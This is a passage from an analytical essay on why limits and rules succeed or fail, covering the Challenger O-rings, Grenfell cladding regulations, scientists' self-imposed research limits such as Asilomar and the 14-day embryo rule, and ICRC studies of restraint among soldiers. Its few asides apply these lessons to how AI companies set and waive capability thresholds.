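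The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident in 1986 as a case of organisational misconduct, but concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that it resulted from a mistake. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that actions that had looked like violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers had together come to see damage to the seals as normal. They examined each damaged seal, made a repair or an adjustment and flew again, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the book popularised Vaughan's term for this process, "the normalization of deviance".

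The engineering record fits this account well. The original design allowed no erosion of the O-rings. In 1984 NASA accepted erosion because it calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches and a test seal had held with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 an O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. NASA attributed this to an inadequate leak test, raised the test pressure and kept flying. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette.

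The two explanations overlap, since a waiver can follow procedure and still be reckless, but they suggest different remedies. If managers broke the rules, NASA needed stricter enforcement. If everyone followed rules that had drifted, enforcement would have changed little, because the limit moved whenever a flight exceeded it and returned safely. A limit defined as "within our experience" cannot prevent this drift, because each such flight becomes part of that experience.

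The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, quoted by Michael (2006) in *Business Ethics*, observed that people tend to soften rules with exceptions until they work like standards, and to write their own rules when given a standard. NASA's managers did the first when they treated a launch constraint as something to discuss before each flight. Builders and officials in England did the second when they turned a vague fire-safety law into a precise test of the wrong thing.

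### Grenfell Tower and walls that "adequately resist" fire

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Behind the panels was combustible foam insulation.

The building regulations set a general standard for such external walls, requiring them to "adequately resist the spread of fire" given the building's height, use and position, but did not specify how to measure this. The government's guidance, Approved Document B, accepted a Class 0 rating for the outer surface of a tall building. This rating came from small laboratory tests of how a surface burns, and a panel with plastic inside could earn it if its aluminium face shielded the plastic. Much of the industry came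 to treat Class 0 as the legal requirement.

The guidance also called for any insulation or "filler material" in the walls of tall buildings to be of limited combustibility. After the fire, the government said that "filler" included the core of a panel, which many designers had never assumed. But the foam insulation was clearly covered and did not meet the guidance either, so vague wording explains only part of what went wrong.

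Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who led the Grenfell Tower public inquiry, found in 2019 that the tower's walls did not comply with the law because they actively promoted the spread of fire. The law's general requirement was therefore broad enough to forbid the cladding, but it failed because nobody who chose or approved the cladding applied that requirement properly before the fire.

The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed decades of failure by government and the construction industry. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed how badly they burned when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to a test wall and marketed the result without mentioning them. The architects,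 the contractors and the local council's building inspectors all failed to check properly, and the firms tended to assume somebody else was responsible for the wall's safety.

The government had also passed up earlier chances to set a firmer limit. After a fatal cladding fire in Scotland in 1999, a committee of MPs recommended that all external cladding be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test. In 2001 government-funded researchers tested panels like those later used at Grenfell, and the panels burned violently. The government did not publish the result and left Class 0 in its guidance.

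In December 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student residences with a floor at least 18 metres above the ground. The ban also covered new work on the external walls of existing buildings of these kinds. With some exceptions, such as seals and window frames, every material in the wall must be in one of the two best European fire classes. A manufacturer can no longer argue that a plastic-cored panel performs adequately as part of a particular wall, and an inspector can check the class on a certificate. In 2022 the government extended the ban to hotels and prohibited the most dangerous metal-and-plastic panels on buildings of any height.

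It is hard to tell how much the ban itself changed what architects choose, because after 72 deaths few would have specified such panels anyway. Its precision also has drawbacks. The ban restricts structural timber in the outer walls of tall flats, including designs that might be safe, while most of it does not apply to a building whose top floor is at 17.5 metres. It also did nothing about panels already in place. In November 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reported that the government might not yet have identified up to 60 percent of the buildings over 11 metres with dangerous cladding.

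The government has since removed Class 0 from its guidance, with effect from March 2025. The inquiry had also recommended adding a warning to the guidance that following it will not necessarily satisfy the law. The warning is accurate, but it leaves designers who consult the guidance for an answer partly unsure whether their designs comply.

### Specifying the result and leaving the method open

The English fire requirement is a performance-based rule, which says what a building must achieve and lets the designer decide how. A prescriptive rule would instead name the materials and dimensions. England moved most of its building regulations to performance-based rules in 1985, and many other countries have made similar changes.

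There are good reasons to prefer performance requirements to prescriptive rules. A rule that calls for a brick wall of a certain thickness doesn't cover materials invented later, and it can force a builder to pay for bricks where something cheaper would be just as safe. Prescriptive rules also tend to address the previous disaster. A performance requirement is harder to evade on a technicality, since a wall that burns like Grenfell's fails to "adequately resist" fire at 17.5 metres as well as at 18.

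Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed the English system for the government after the fire, broadly accepted this reasoning. In her 2018 report, she favoured clearer responsibility and a stronger regulator over a longer list of prohibitions, but the government still announced its ban.

The approach had already failed badly in New Zealand. The country's building code of the early 1990s required walls to keep out water that could cause damage and left builders free to choose the method. Many fixed a thin plaster-like cladding directly to the frame, with no gap for water to drain. Official technical documents also came to accept untreated pine frames, which were cheaper but rotted quickly once wet. Water entered around windows and at joints, and the frames decayed out of sight. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would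 cost 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars, with wide uncertainty about both figures.

The requirement to keep water out was sensible, and every leaking house broke it. But a leak might take years to show, and by then the developer had often closed the company that built the house. Councils and private certifiers had approved the designs in advance, mostly by judging whether they looked likely to work, and the private certifiers competed for builders' business. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the case, argued that the system had given builders flexibility without making anybody properly accountable for the results.

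New Zealand kept its performance-based code but added many more controls. A new Building Act in 2004 introduced licences for builders and designers and accreditation for the bodies that approve plans. Revised technical documents specified treated timber and, in riskier designs, a drained cavity behind the cladding.

A performance requirement seems to work best when somebody can test the result before it matters, or can make the builder pay if it fails. Engineers can put a test load on a bridge before it opens, but nobody can quickly test whether a wall will stay dry for 15 years. In such cases an inspector can only check the choice of method in time, which is a strong argument for prescribing at least part of the method.

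### Who decides, who overrides and who must prove the case

All these failures involved a limit of some kind, so the wording was only part of the problem. At Grenfell, each firm could assume that another had applied the requirement. England's Building Safety Act of 2022 is meant to prevent this by giving named parties legal duties and creating a regulator for high-rise residential buildings. Since October 2023, a developer may not start building a new one until the regulator has approved the design. The regulator was supposed to decide within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many applications took far longer, and housebuilders complained that the delays were holding up thousands of homes.

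The power to override a limit matters as much as the power to apply it. Mulloy imposed the 1985 launch constraint, was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly, and could waive the constraint without telling anyone senior. A limit restrains little when one person holds all three roles. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing another seven astronauts, the investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. They did not think NASA simply needed more rules, and wrote in a passage Michael quotes that loyalty to hierarchy and procedure had displaced respect for the engineers' expertise.

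The power to stop work and the power to override a stop should also belong to different people. A false alarm usually does less harm than a disaster, so it makes sense to let many people stop the work, as the nurses in Michigan could when a doctor skipped a step, and to let very few restart it. Boisjoly and Thompson knew more about the O-rings than anyone else in the room but could only advise. An AI company that lets the executive in charge of a release also waive its capability thresholds puts that executive in the same position as Mulloy.

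The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a disaster would cost *L*, a delay would cost *D*, and the disaster has probability *p* if the work goes ahead. Delay is the better choice when

*p* > *D* / *L*.

If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for warmer weather, NASA should wait whenever the risk that waiting would remove exceeds 0.1 percent. Thiokol's engineers were instead required to show that failure was close to certain. On the evidence available that night, nobody could have shown that the risk was below 0.1 percent or that it was near 100 percent, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. Even the accident did not supply the proof that NASA's managers wanted, because five of the joints held, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly.

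Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed is also risky, because nobody can prove that a rocket or a building is perfectly safe. Unless the limit specifies what evidence is enough, cautious officials can delay a project forever and impatient ones can declare themselves satisfied. Thiokol's advice would have been stronger if it had included a test for lifting the limit, such as a full-size joint sealing correctly several times at the forecast temperature.

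## Limits scientists placed on their own research

Thiokol's engineers could advise against a launch but could not stop it. Scientists who fear their own experiments often have more control, because they can decline to do them. Their requests to one another and to governments range from appeals to conscience to a limit measured in days.

### The atomic scientists' appeals in 1945

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined the work because they feared Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

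Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory proposed showing the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island. Their case in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) was more political than moral. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that any international agreement needed and start an arms race, and that other nations might overcome America's head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

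Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then tried a moral appeal. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues that his petition rested on "purely moral considerations" and conceded that its chance of influencing events might be small. The early version reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* asked the president not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people at the laboratory signed it. Szilard rewrote it to attract more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 70 signatures, including his own. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them.

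The final petition was thus fairly concrete, since it named an act and a condition that anybody could have checked. It was weak because the signatories did not make the decision and could not reach the people who did. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told James Franck that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town. The museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and President Truman never saw it.

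Truman might well have rejected it anyway. The four physicists the Interim Committee consulted, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, disagreed with their Chicago colleagues. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", though they disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems.

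The Chicago scientists were not united either. Daniels (1945) reported the preferences of 150 of them in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. Only 15 percent wanted the most effective military use, while 26 percent wanted a demonstration in America before Japanese observers. The largest group, 46 percent, chose "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new opportunity to surrender. That phrase could mean an explosion over empty land or the bombing of a town, so officials on either side of the argument could have claimed that group's support.

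Scientists on the Manhattan Project could choose to stop working on the bomb. Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. In *Rotblat Account*, written 40 years later, he recalled that the German threat had been the main motive for many colleagues who stayed. The reason they most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some expected it to save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used. Nobody seems to have agreed in advance to stop if Germany dropped out of the race, and by the time it did, the scientists had plenty of other reasons to continue.

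### Gene-edited babies and "broad societal consensus"

In the 2010s a technique called CRISPR made it much easier to change chosen genes, including those in human embryos, whose descendants would inherit the change. A group of prominent biologists and ethicists called for a moratorium in April 2015. That December the organisers of a summit in Washington, convened by the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China, said in a joint statement that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

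The statement was clear enough about the forbidden act, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but much vaguer about the conditions for lifting the limit. The organisers did not say who would judge whether society had reached a consensus, in which country, or on what evidence.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent infection at conception, and the safety of the editing was still very uncertain. The experiment therefore did not meet the 2015 conditions, even interpreted generously.

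He Jiankui also broke a more precise rule, so vague wording doesn't explain this breach very well. Chinese health regulations from 2003 prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction, although they carried no criminal penalty. A court later found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

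He Jiankui could use general principles to justify his experiment. When he announced the births, he and his colleagues published five ethical principles of their own, starting with "mercy for families in need". The journal later retracted the article because they had not disclosed their experiment. He had also prepared promotional videos, so he probably expected at least some public admiration.

Cook-Deegan describes a similar earlier case in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997). In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately violated American rules by putting spliced DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cline lost his post as department head and several grants. Cook-Deegan concluded that scientific priority and fame are "powerfully seductive", and that safeguards are therefore most important where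 the rewards are greatest.

The vagueness of the 2015 statement may have mattered more for the bystanders. Several American scientists had known about He's plans or the pregnancy, and some had urged him not to proceed, but none spoke out publicly. Under the statement, they had no duty to report what they knew and nobody to report it to.

Only one team is known to have broken the limit, although many laboratories could edit embryos. This good record is only partly due to the statement, because many countries already had laws against the practice and few patients needed it.

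More exact bans have their own problems. Cook-Deegan discusses a 1995 proposal to help women with faulty mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a few genes of their own. Doctors would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a donor's egg, so that her children, and her daughters' children, would inherit healthy mitochondria. German law probably made this procedure a crime, although legislators had been worried about designing people's traits. The American review committee had said only that it would "not at present" consider proposals for inherited changes, so it could revise its position without new legislation.

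### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses only left-handed amino acids in proteins and only right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* explains that natural enzymes seem unable to read mirror DNA and that mirror proteins probably resist being broken down. Those properties are useful in a drug but could be disastrous in a living bacterium made entirely of mirror molecules, because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise or digest it.

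Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024. They recommended that nobody be allowed to try to create them, and that funders declare they will not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would be safe. Adamala's own laboratory had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

The response in 2025 was mostly meetings, and philanthropic funders paid for much of the discussion. In February, 300 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the future of biotechnology, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* recounts. The MIT Media Lab's *on trust* mentions an agreement to forgo research on mirror organisms as one possible outcome of the meeting. Participants eventually published 27 statements on biotechnology, which Rice University has archived.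 Scientists held further meetings about mirror life in Paris and Manchester.

Scientists agree far more about the catastrophe to avoid, the creation of a mirror bacterium, than about where research should stop before reaching it. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, would let chemists make mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to set the limit at the mirror ribosome. Others, including Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror enzymes, object to restricting work on molecules.

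Complying has also required almost nobody to give up a result within reach so far, because Adamala and colleagues thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. By contrast, the biologists who first met at Asilomar 50 years earlier paused experiments that they could have begun the same week.

### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and multiply it in bacteria. They commonly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some feared that a spliced strain might escape and spread a cancer gene or a toxin. Paul Berg of Stanford had already dropped a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria after a colleague objected. Then other laboratories began requesting plasmids, the rings of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of these laboratories were planning the kind of experiment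 Berg had given up.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, calling on scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For a third type, putting animal DNA into bacteria, they wrote only that plans "should be carefully weighed". A biologist could tell at once whether an experiment was one of the first two types, but nobody could have shown that a colleague had failed to weigh a plan carefully.

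The pause was meant to last until scientists had evaluated the dangers, and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 people attended the meeting at Asilomar in February 1975. They replaced most of the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

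| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Dangers can be assessed accurately and should be very small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New kinds of organism unlikely to cause more disease | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for procedures that create sprays |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something harmful | Gloves; air pressure below that outside; microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
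| High | Possibly severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated waste; microbes rigorously tested for confinement |

A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues expected their risk ratings to change and called them interim assignments.

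The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biology, adopted the draft as interim rules on the day the conference ended. In June 1976 it issued full guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels for how weakened the microbes had to be. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, though Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded scientists followed them voluntarily.

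Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the original pause. Both had helped organise it, but Cook-Deegan, who had not, also found no known violation. This is probably the best record of any limit scientists have set themselves. But nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, so a breach could have gone unnoticed. The full pause also lasted only about seven months, relatively few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many of them depended on Berg's circle for their plasmids.

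One breach of the later NIH guidelines stayed hidden from the public for months. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, became the first person to clone a mammalian gene, the rat gene for insulin. He used a plasmid that an NIH committee had approved, but apparently did not realise that NIH's director also had to certify it. By Cook-Deegan's account, he had known of the mistake for almost a month when he confirmed his success on 2 March. He destroyed the bacteria later that month and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. A journalist revealed the breach in September. The certified plasmid was less safe than the one it replaced, so following the rule slightly increased the danger.

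Charles Thomas of Harvard is a more encouraging example. He openly called the dangers imaginary. When activists found a form missing from his NIH file, investigators questioned the people in his laboratory and concluded that his work had always complied. NIH still suspended his gene-splicing funding for five months. A moral warning would have had little effect on someone who saw no danger, but he followed a definite rule that his funding depended on.

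Cook-Deegan attributes the general compliance first to fear of the organisms, and later to fear that a breach would damage public trust. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned it. Lawyers at Asilomar had also warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. Restraint was therefore in the scientists' own interest.

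The limits were also temporary and could be relaxed in light of new evidence. NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978. By 1995, after millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, most of this work was unregulated in the United States. The pause is good evidence that scientists will stop for a short time, but not that stopping averted a disaster. Cook-Deegan doubted that scientists would have respected heavier or less flexible rules for long, as the risks came to look speculative and the rewards grew. Stanford had already applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the pause.

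### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept the meeting to laboratory safety. Berg and Singer explain that they deliberately left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. The meeting also gave little attention to biological weapons, which an international treaty prohibited from the following month. The history paper *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the possible use of the new technique to develop such weapons one of the meeting's most significant but under-studied aspects.

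Critics object more to the precedent than to the rules. Shobita Parthasarathy, quoted in the Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), argues that the Asilomar meeting reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide such rules and that physical risks matter most. When genetically modified crops spread, Western scientists dismissed the objections of farmers and governments in poorer countries, who worried about patents and livelihoods. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, concludes that such self-regulation won scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

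The criticism is fair, but the narrow agenda probably also made the rules possible. In three days, 150 people could match experiments to air locks and safety cabinets, but they could not have settled who should own a gene. Public involvement need not lead to vague or hostile rules. In Cambridge, a wider public helped set the rules, and the city council replaced its ban with local ordinances. Biogen then built its pilot plant there because the rules were consistent and enforceable, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

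### The 14-day limit on human embryos

The limit on growing human embryos is simpler than anything agreed at Asilomar. Researchers must stop within 14 days of fertilisation. An American government advisory board proposed this limit in 1979, the year after the birth of the first baby conceived in a laboratory. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

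The 14-day limit has some basis in biology. At about 14 days, a groove called the primitive streak forms along the future axis of the body, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. But the committee could have defended a different limit, such as the appearance of the first signs of a nervous system about a week later. Warnock valued the number largely because people who disagreed about the moral status of embryos could still agree on whether 14 days had passed.

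British law imposes the 14-day limit on embryo research in every laboratory, and breaking it can mean up to ten years in prison. About a dozen other countries have also made the limit law. The United States instead refused to fund any embryo research for most of the period. Cook-Deegan found that scientists respected this refusal, but that the work moved to private clinics, where the government could neither control nor monitor it. American scientists observed the 14-day limit as a professional guideline.

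For decades, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos did not restrict anyone's research, because embryos in the laboratory died after about a week. Perfect compliance in those years is therefore not evidence of scientists' restraint. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for up to 13 days, and both ended their experiments because of the limit. The New York team did so although no federal law required it, which is much stronger evidence that a clear number can change what scientists do.

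Pressure to extend the limit began almost at once. Many miscarriages and birth defects originate in the third and fourth weeks, when embryos are very hard to study. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer embryo culture from its list of forbidden work and recommended case-by-case review with public support. The Health Council of the Netherlands proposed a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024, though only Parliament can change British law on this.

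There is a serious medical case for extending the 14-day limit, and the people who chose it never claimed that it marked an exact moral boundary. But opponents can reasonably object that a limit hardly restricts research if it is moved as soon as someone can reach it. AI companies will face the same objection if they set thresholds for abilities their models lacked and revise them once a model comes close. A test for when to change the limit, which Thiokol's advice also lacked, would make the objection easier to answer.

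Scientists have found a way to study later development without breaking the rule. In 2023 a team in Israel used stem cells, with no egg or sperm, to build structures that closely resemble a 14-day embryo. The legal limit is counted from fertilisation, so it does not apply to these models. A voluntary British code published in 2024 forbids placing them in a womb but sets no single time limit. A committee reviews each project and decides how long the model may grow.

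## Giving the moral reason with the rule: research on soldiers

Scientists could obey the 14-day limit on embryo research without agreeing on a moral reason for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has studied whether soldiers obey a limit better when they also hear the moral reason for it, and it has changed its conclusion. The ICRC helps victims of war and teaches armies and rebel groups the law of war, which forbids acts such as attacking civilians and killing prisoners.

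### The case for law without morality

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004), in *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, advised the ICRC to treat the law of war as "a legal and political matter rather than as a moral one". They drew on a 1999 survey of some 15,000 civilians and fighters in 15 war zones. About 100 current or former fighters also answered questionnaires in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo.

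People in every region accepted the general principles, whether they justified them by religion or by human rights. Agreement weakened when the researchers asked about specific dilemmas, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who are helping the enemy. The ICRC's teaching led more people to acknowledge the rules but had no direct effect on whether they intended to apply them.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard explained this gap partly by obedience, drawing on the work of the American psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the 1960s, Milgram found that many ordinary volunteers would follow orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. He argued that people in a hierarchy stop judging whether an act is right and concentrate on doing what the authority expects. Violations seemed to occur more often because nobody had given a specific order against them, or because superiors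 hinted that they would tolerate them, than because commanders had ordered them.

The rest of the explanation was moral disengagement, which resembles the moral rationalisation in the experiments on dishonesty. Fighters may see themselves as the real victims, point to the enemy's crimes, call a massacre a "mopping-up operation" or describe the enemy as vermin. Each violation makes the next one easier, because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier ones were wrong.

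Killing a prisoner remains illegal even if fighters persuade themselves that it was justified. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard wrote that a legal norm "draws an easily identifiable red line", while values are broader and more relative. In their data, people who saw the rules as law were less tolerant of violations.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard therefore wanted the ICRC to spend less effort on persuading individual fighters and more on influencing commanders. They argued that armies should turn the law into specific orders, train soldiers to follow them and punish even minor breaches. They accepted that people keep to a rule for longer when they believe in it, but thought most soldiers would obey a commander they considered legitimate, even against their own conscience.

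The evidence for preferring law to morality is weaker than this advice suggests. The fighters described their attitudes and intentions, but the researchers did not observe their conduct. In the foreword to the project's literature survey, Frésard (2004) and Muñoz-Rojas quoted a sociologist's warning that interview answers have "practically no statistical relationship" to how the same people later act. People who think of the rules as law may also have had better training or stricter commanders. The findings reasonably support giving clear orders, but the study never compared orders with and without a moral reason.

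### Harm that the law allows

In *Behaviour in war*, the legal scholar Dale Stephens (2015) argued that the ICRC study had relied too much on the law as a neutral guide. Many provisions of the law of war leave room for judgement. One forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula determines how many deaths are excessive, so two commanders who both want to obey may decide differently. This provision is a standard, like the English requirement that walls "adequately resist" fire, and Stephens thought moral questions were a proper part of applying it.

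He also thought the study focused too much on soldiers who break the law and too little on unnecessary harm that the law permits. A commander may be legally allowed to accept some civilian deaths and still have good reasons to avoid them. In Afghanistan, for example, researchers found that support for the Taliban rose when international forces harmed civilians, while harm by the Taliban did not raise support for the international forces. Soldiers who ask only whether an attack is legal have little reason to do better than the law requires, much as American financial officers felt free to arrange leases just under the 90 percent line.

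### Law joined to a group's own values

The ICRC revised its advice in 2018. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, by Terry and McQuinn, brought together new research on state armies and other armed groups. The political scientist Andrew Bell studied 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. Other researchers studied two rebel forces in Colombia, two Islamist groups in Mali and cattle-guarding groups in South Sudan.

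Terry and McQuinn kept much of the earlier advice, including training, orders and punishment for forces with a firm hierarchy. But they concluded that the law influences behaviour more when teachers combine it with the values behind it. In their view, restraint is more likely to last if soldiers come to regard an atrocity as "not who we are" as well as against the law. In *Behind the scenes*, they give an example from South Sudan, where the ICRC compared war to a wrestling match in which women, children, the elderly and the sick are not worthy opponents, so nobody should draw them into the fight.

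The threat of punishment under their own country's law influenced the Australian and Philippine soldiers more than the threat of punishment under international law, and informal norms and "army values" influenced them more than either. Such values may matter most in small units far from headquarters, where commanders cannot easily enforce orders. But these findings come from surveys and interviews, and soldiers may prefer to say that they spare civilians out of honour rather than fear of prison.

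Terry and McQuinn also objected to the claim that soldiers lack moral autonomy, on the grounds that courts do not accept "I was only following orders" as a defence. This argument is weak because a court can hold people responsible for giving in to pressure even when most people give in to it.

One of Bell's experiments came closer to separating law from morality. Soldiers advised an imaginary commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where the attack would probably kill civilians. One group received no further information. A second was told that the unit's legal officer thought the attack would break the law of war, a third was told that most of the unit thought it unethical, and a fourth was told both. Australian officers' support for the attack fell most when they heard both objections. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, support was close to neutral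 among soldiers who heard only their comrades' opinion and negative among those who heard both.

This does not quite show that a rule works better with its reason, because the soldiers learned only what a lawyer and their comrades had concluded, not why the law forbids such an attack. The fourth group also heard two objections instead of one, so a second lawyer might have had the same effect as the comrades. If Bell divided the Australians evenly, only about 100 of them answered each version.

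A related experiment varied the share of comrades who objected to an attack. Their objections moved soldiers towards restraint, but the effect diminished once the share passed half. Terry and McQuinn inferred that the ICRC does not need to persuade every member of a unit.

### What soldiers did

Bell also compared American units in Iraq and Afghanistan and found that those whose officers had received more intensive training in restraint committed less violence against civilians, even after allowing for the officers' ability as combat leaders. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because it concerns what soldiers did. But the officers presumably did not receive their training at random, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the legal part of the training from that of the moral part.

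A week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College showed how fatigue and authority can override good intentions. Instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many cadets took part, and were shocked when the college later played them recordings of what they had done. The result fits the 2004 account of obedience well. The college has since added ethics training under similar stress, and found that it made cadets more likely to adopt norms of restraint.

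*This is who we are* (Trew, 2025) describes far worse acts by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. An official inquiry found credible evidence of 23 incidents between 2005 and 2016 in which they unlawfully killed people who were not fighting or could no longer fight. Nobody involved claimed to have thought the killings were legal. Some soldiers carried weapons or radios to place beside bodies. They probably began doing this to avoid questions when someone they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed, but it later helped conceal murders.

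The prohibition therefore failed, although it was clear and everyone understood it. The soldiers did have shared values. They put the success of the mission and their own protection above rules they considered wrong, and their loyalty to one another made those rules easier to break. Telling people "This is not who we are" restrains them only if their group sees restraint as part of its identity.

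The Colombian rebels show that strong values can both limit violence and justify it. The FARC and the smaller ELN both punished rape with death, and the FARC also taught its fighters that rape was alien to the movement. Recorded rapes by the rebels were rare compared with those by paramilitaries, although victims often do not report rape. The rule was specific, the penalty severe and the indoctrination intense, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But the FARC's ideology also justified killing and kidnapping "class enemies", and it committed far more massacres than the ELN, even allowing for its greater size. The ELN's beliefs drew on Catholic teaching, and it spoke of "humanising" war. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard had worried that moral arguments could be flexible in this way.

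A precise request can also succeed for reasons unrelated to law or morality. In April 2017 fighters looted the town of Kodok in South Sudan but spared the inside of its hospital, which the ICRC had evacuated and padlocked. ICRC staff had asked commanders at several levels on each side to respect the hospital. The same approach failed to protect hospitals elsewhere, and the ICRC concluded that commanders in Kodok had spared this one largely because they wanted to keep the population from leaving.

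### Detailed instructions and good faith

Values and detailed orders may also interfere with each other. Someone given a long list of requirements, who knows that a supervisor will check them, may do only what the list says. Researchers call this crowding out, because outside control replaces a person's own wish to do the job well.

Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, tested the idea by asking people to edit a document. The eight versions of the instructions were either general or detailed, did or did not refer to good faith, and did or did not come with a review of the work. Participants could edit in different ways and to different degrees, so the researchers could measure separately whether they followed the instructions and how well they did the job.

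Boussalis and colleagues expected detailed instructions to improve compliance but harm performance and trust when combined with a review, and to strengthen people's commitment when combined with an appeal to good faith. They found that detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones. They linked this result to tasks, such as editing, in which people need information and guidance.

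The benefit may therefore be smaller for experts who know more than the person instructing them. For example, a safety tester at an AI company could run all 20 tests on a required list and ignore a strange result that none of them covers. The list would then improve compliance but reduce effort beyond what it requires. This is conjecture, since the experiment involved neither soldiers nor safety testers, and its editing task put no lives at stake.

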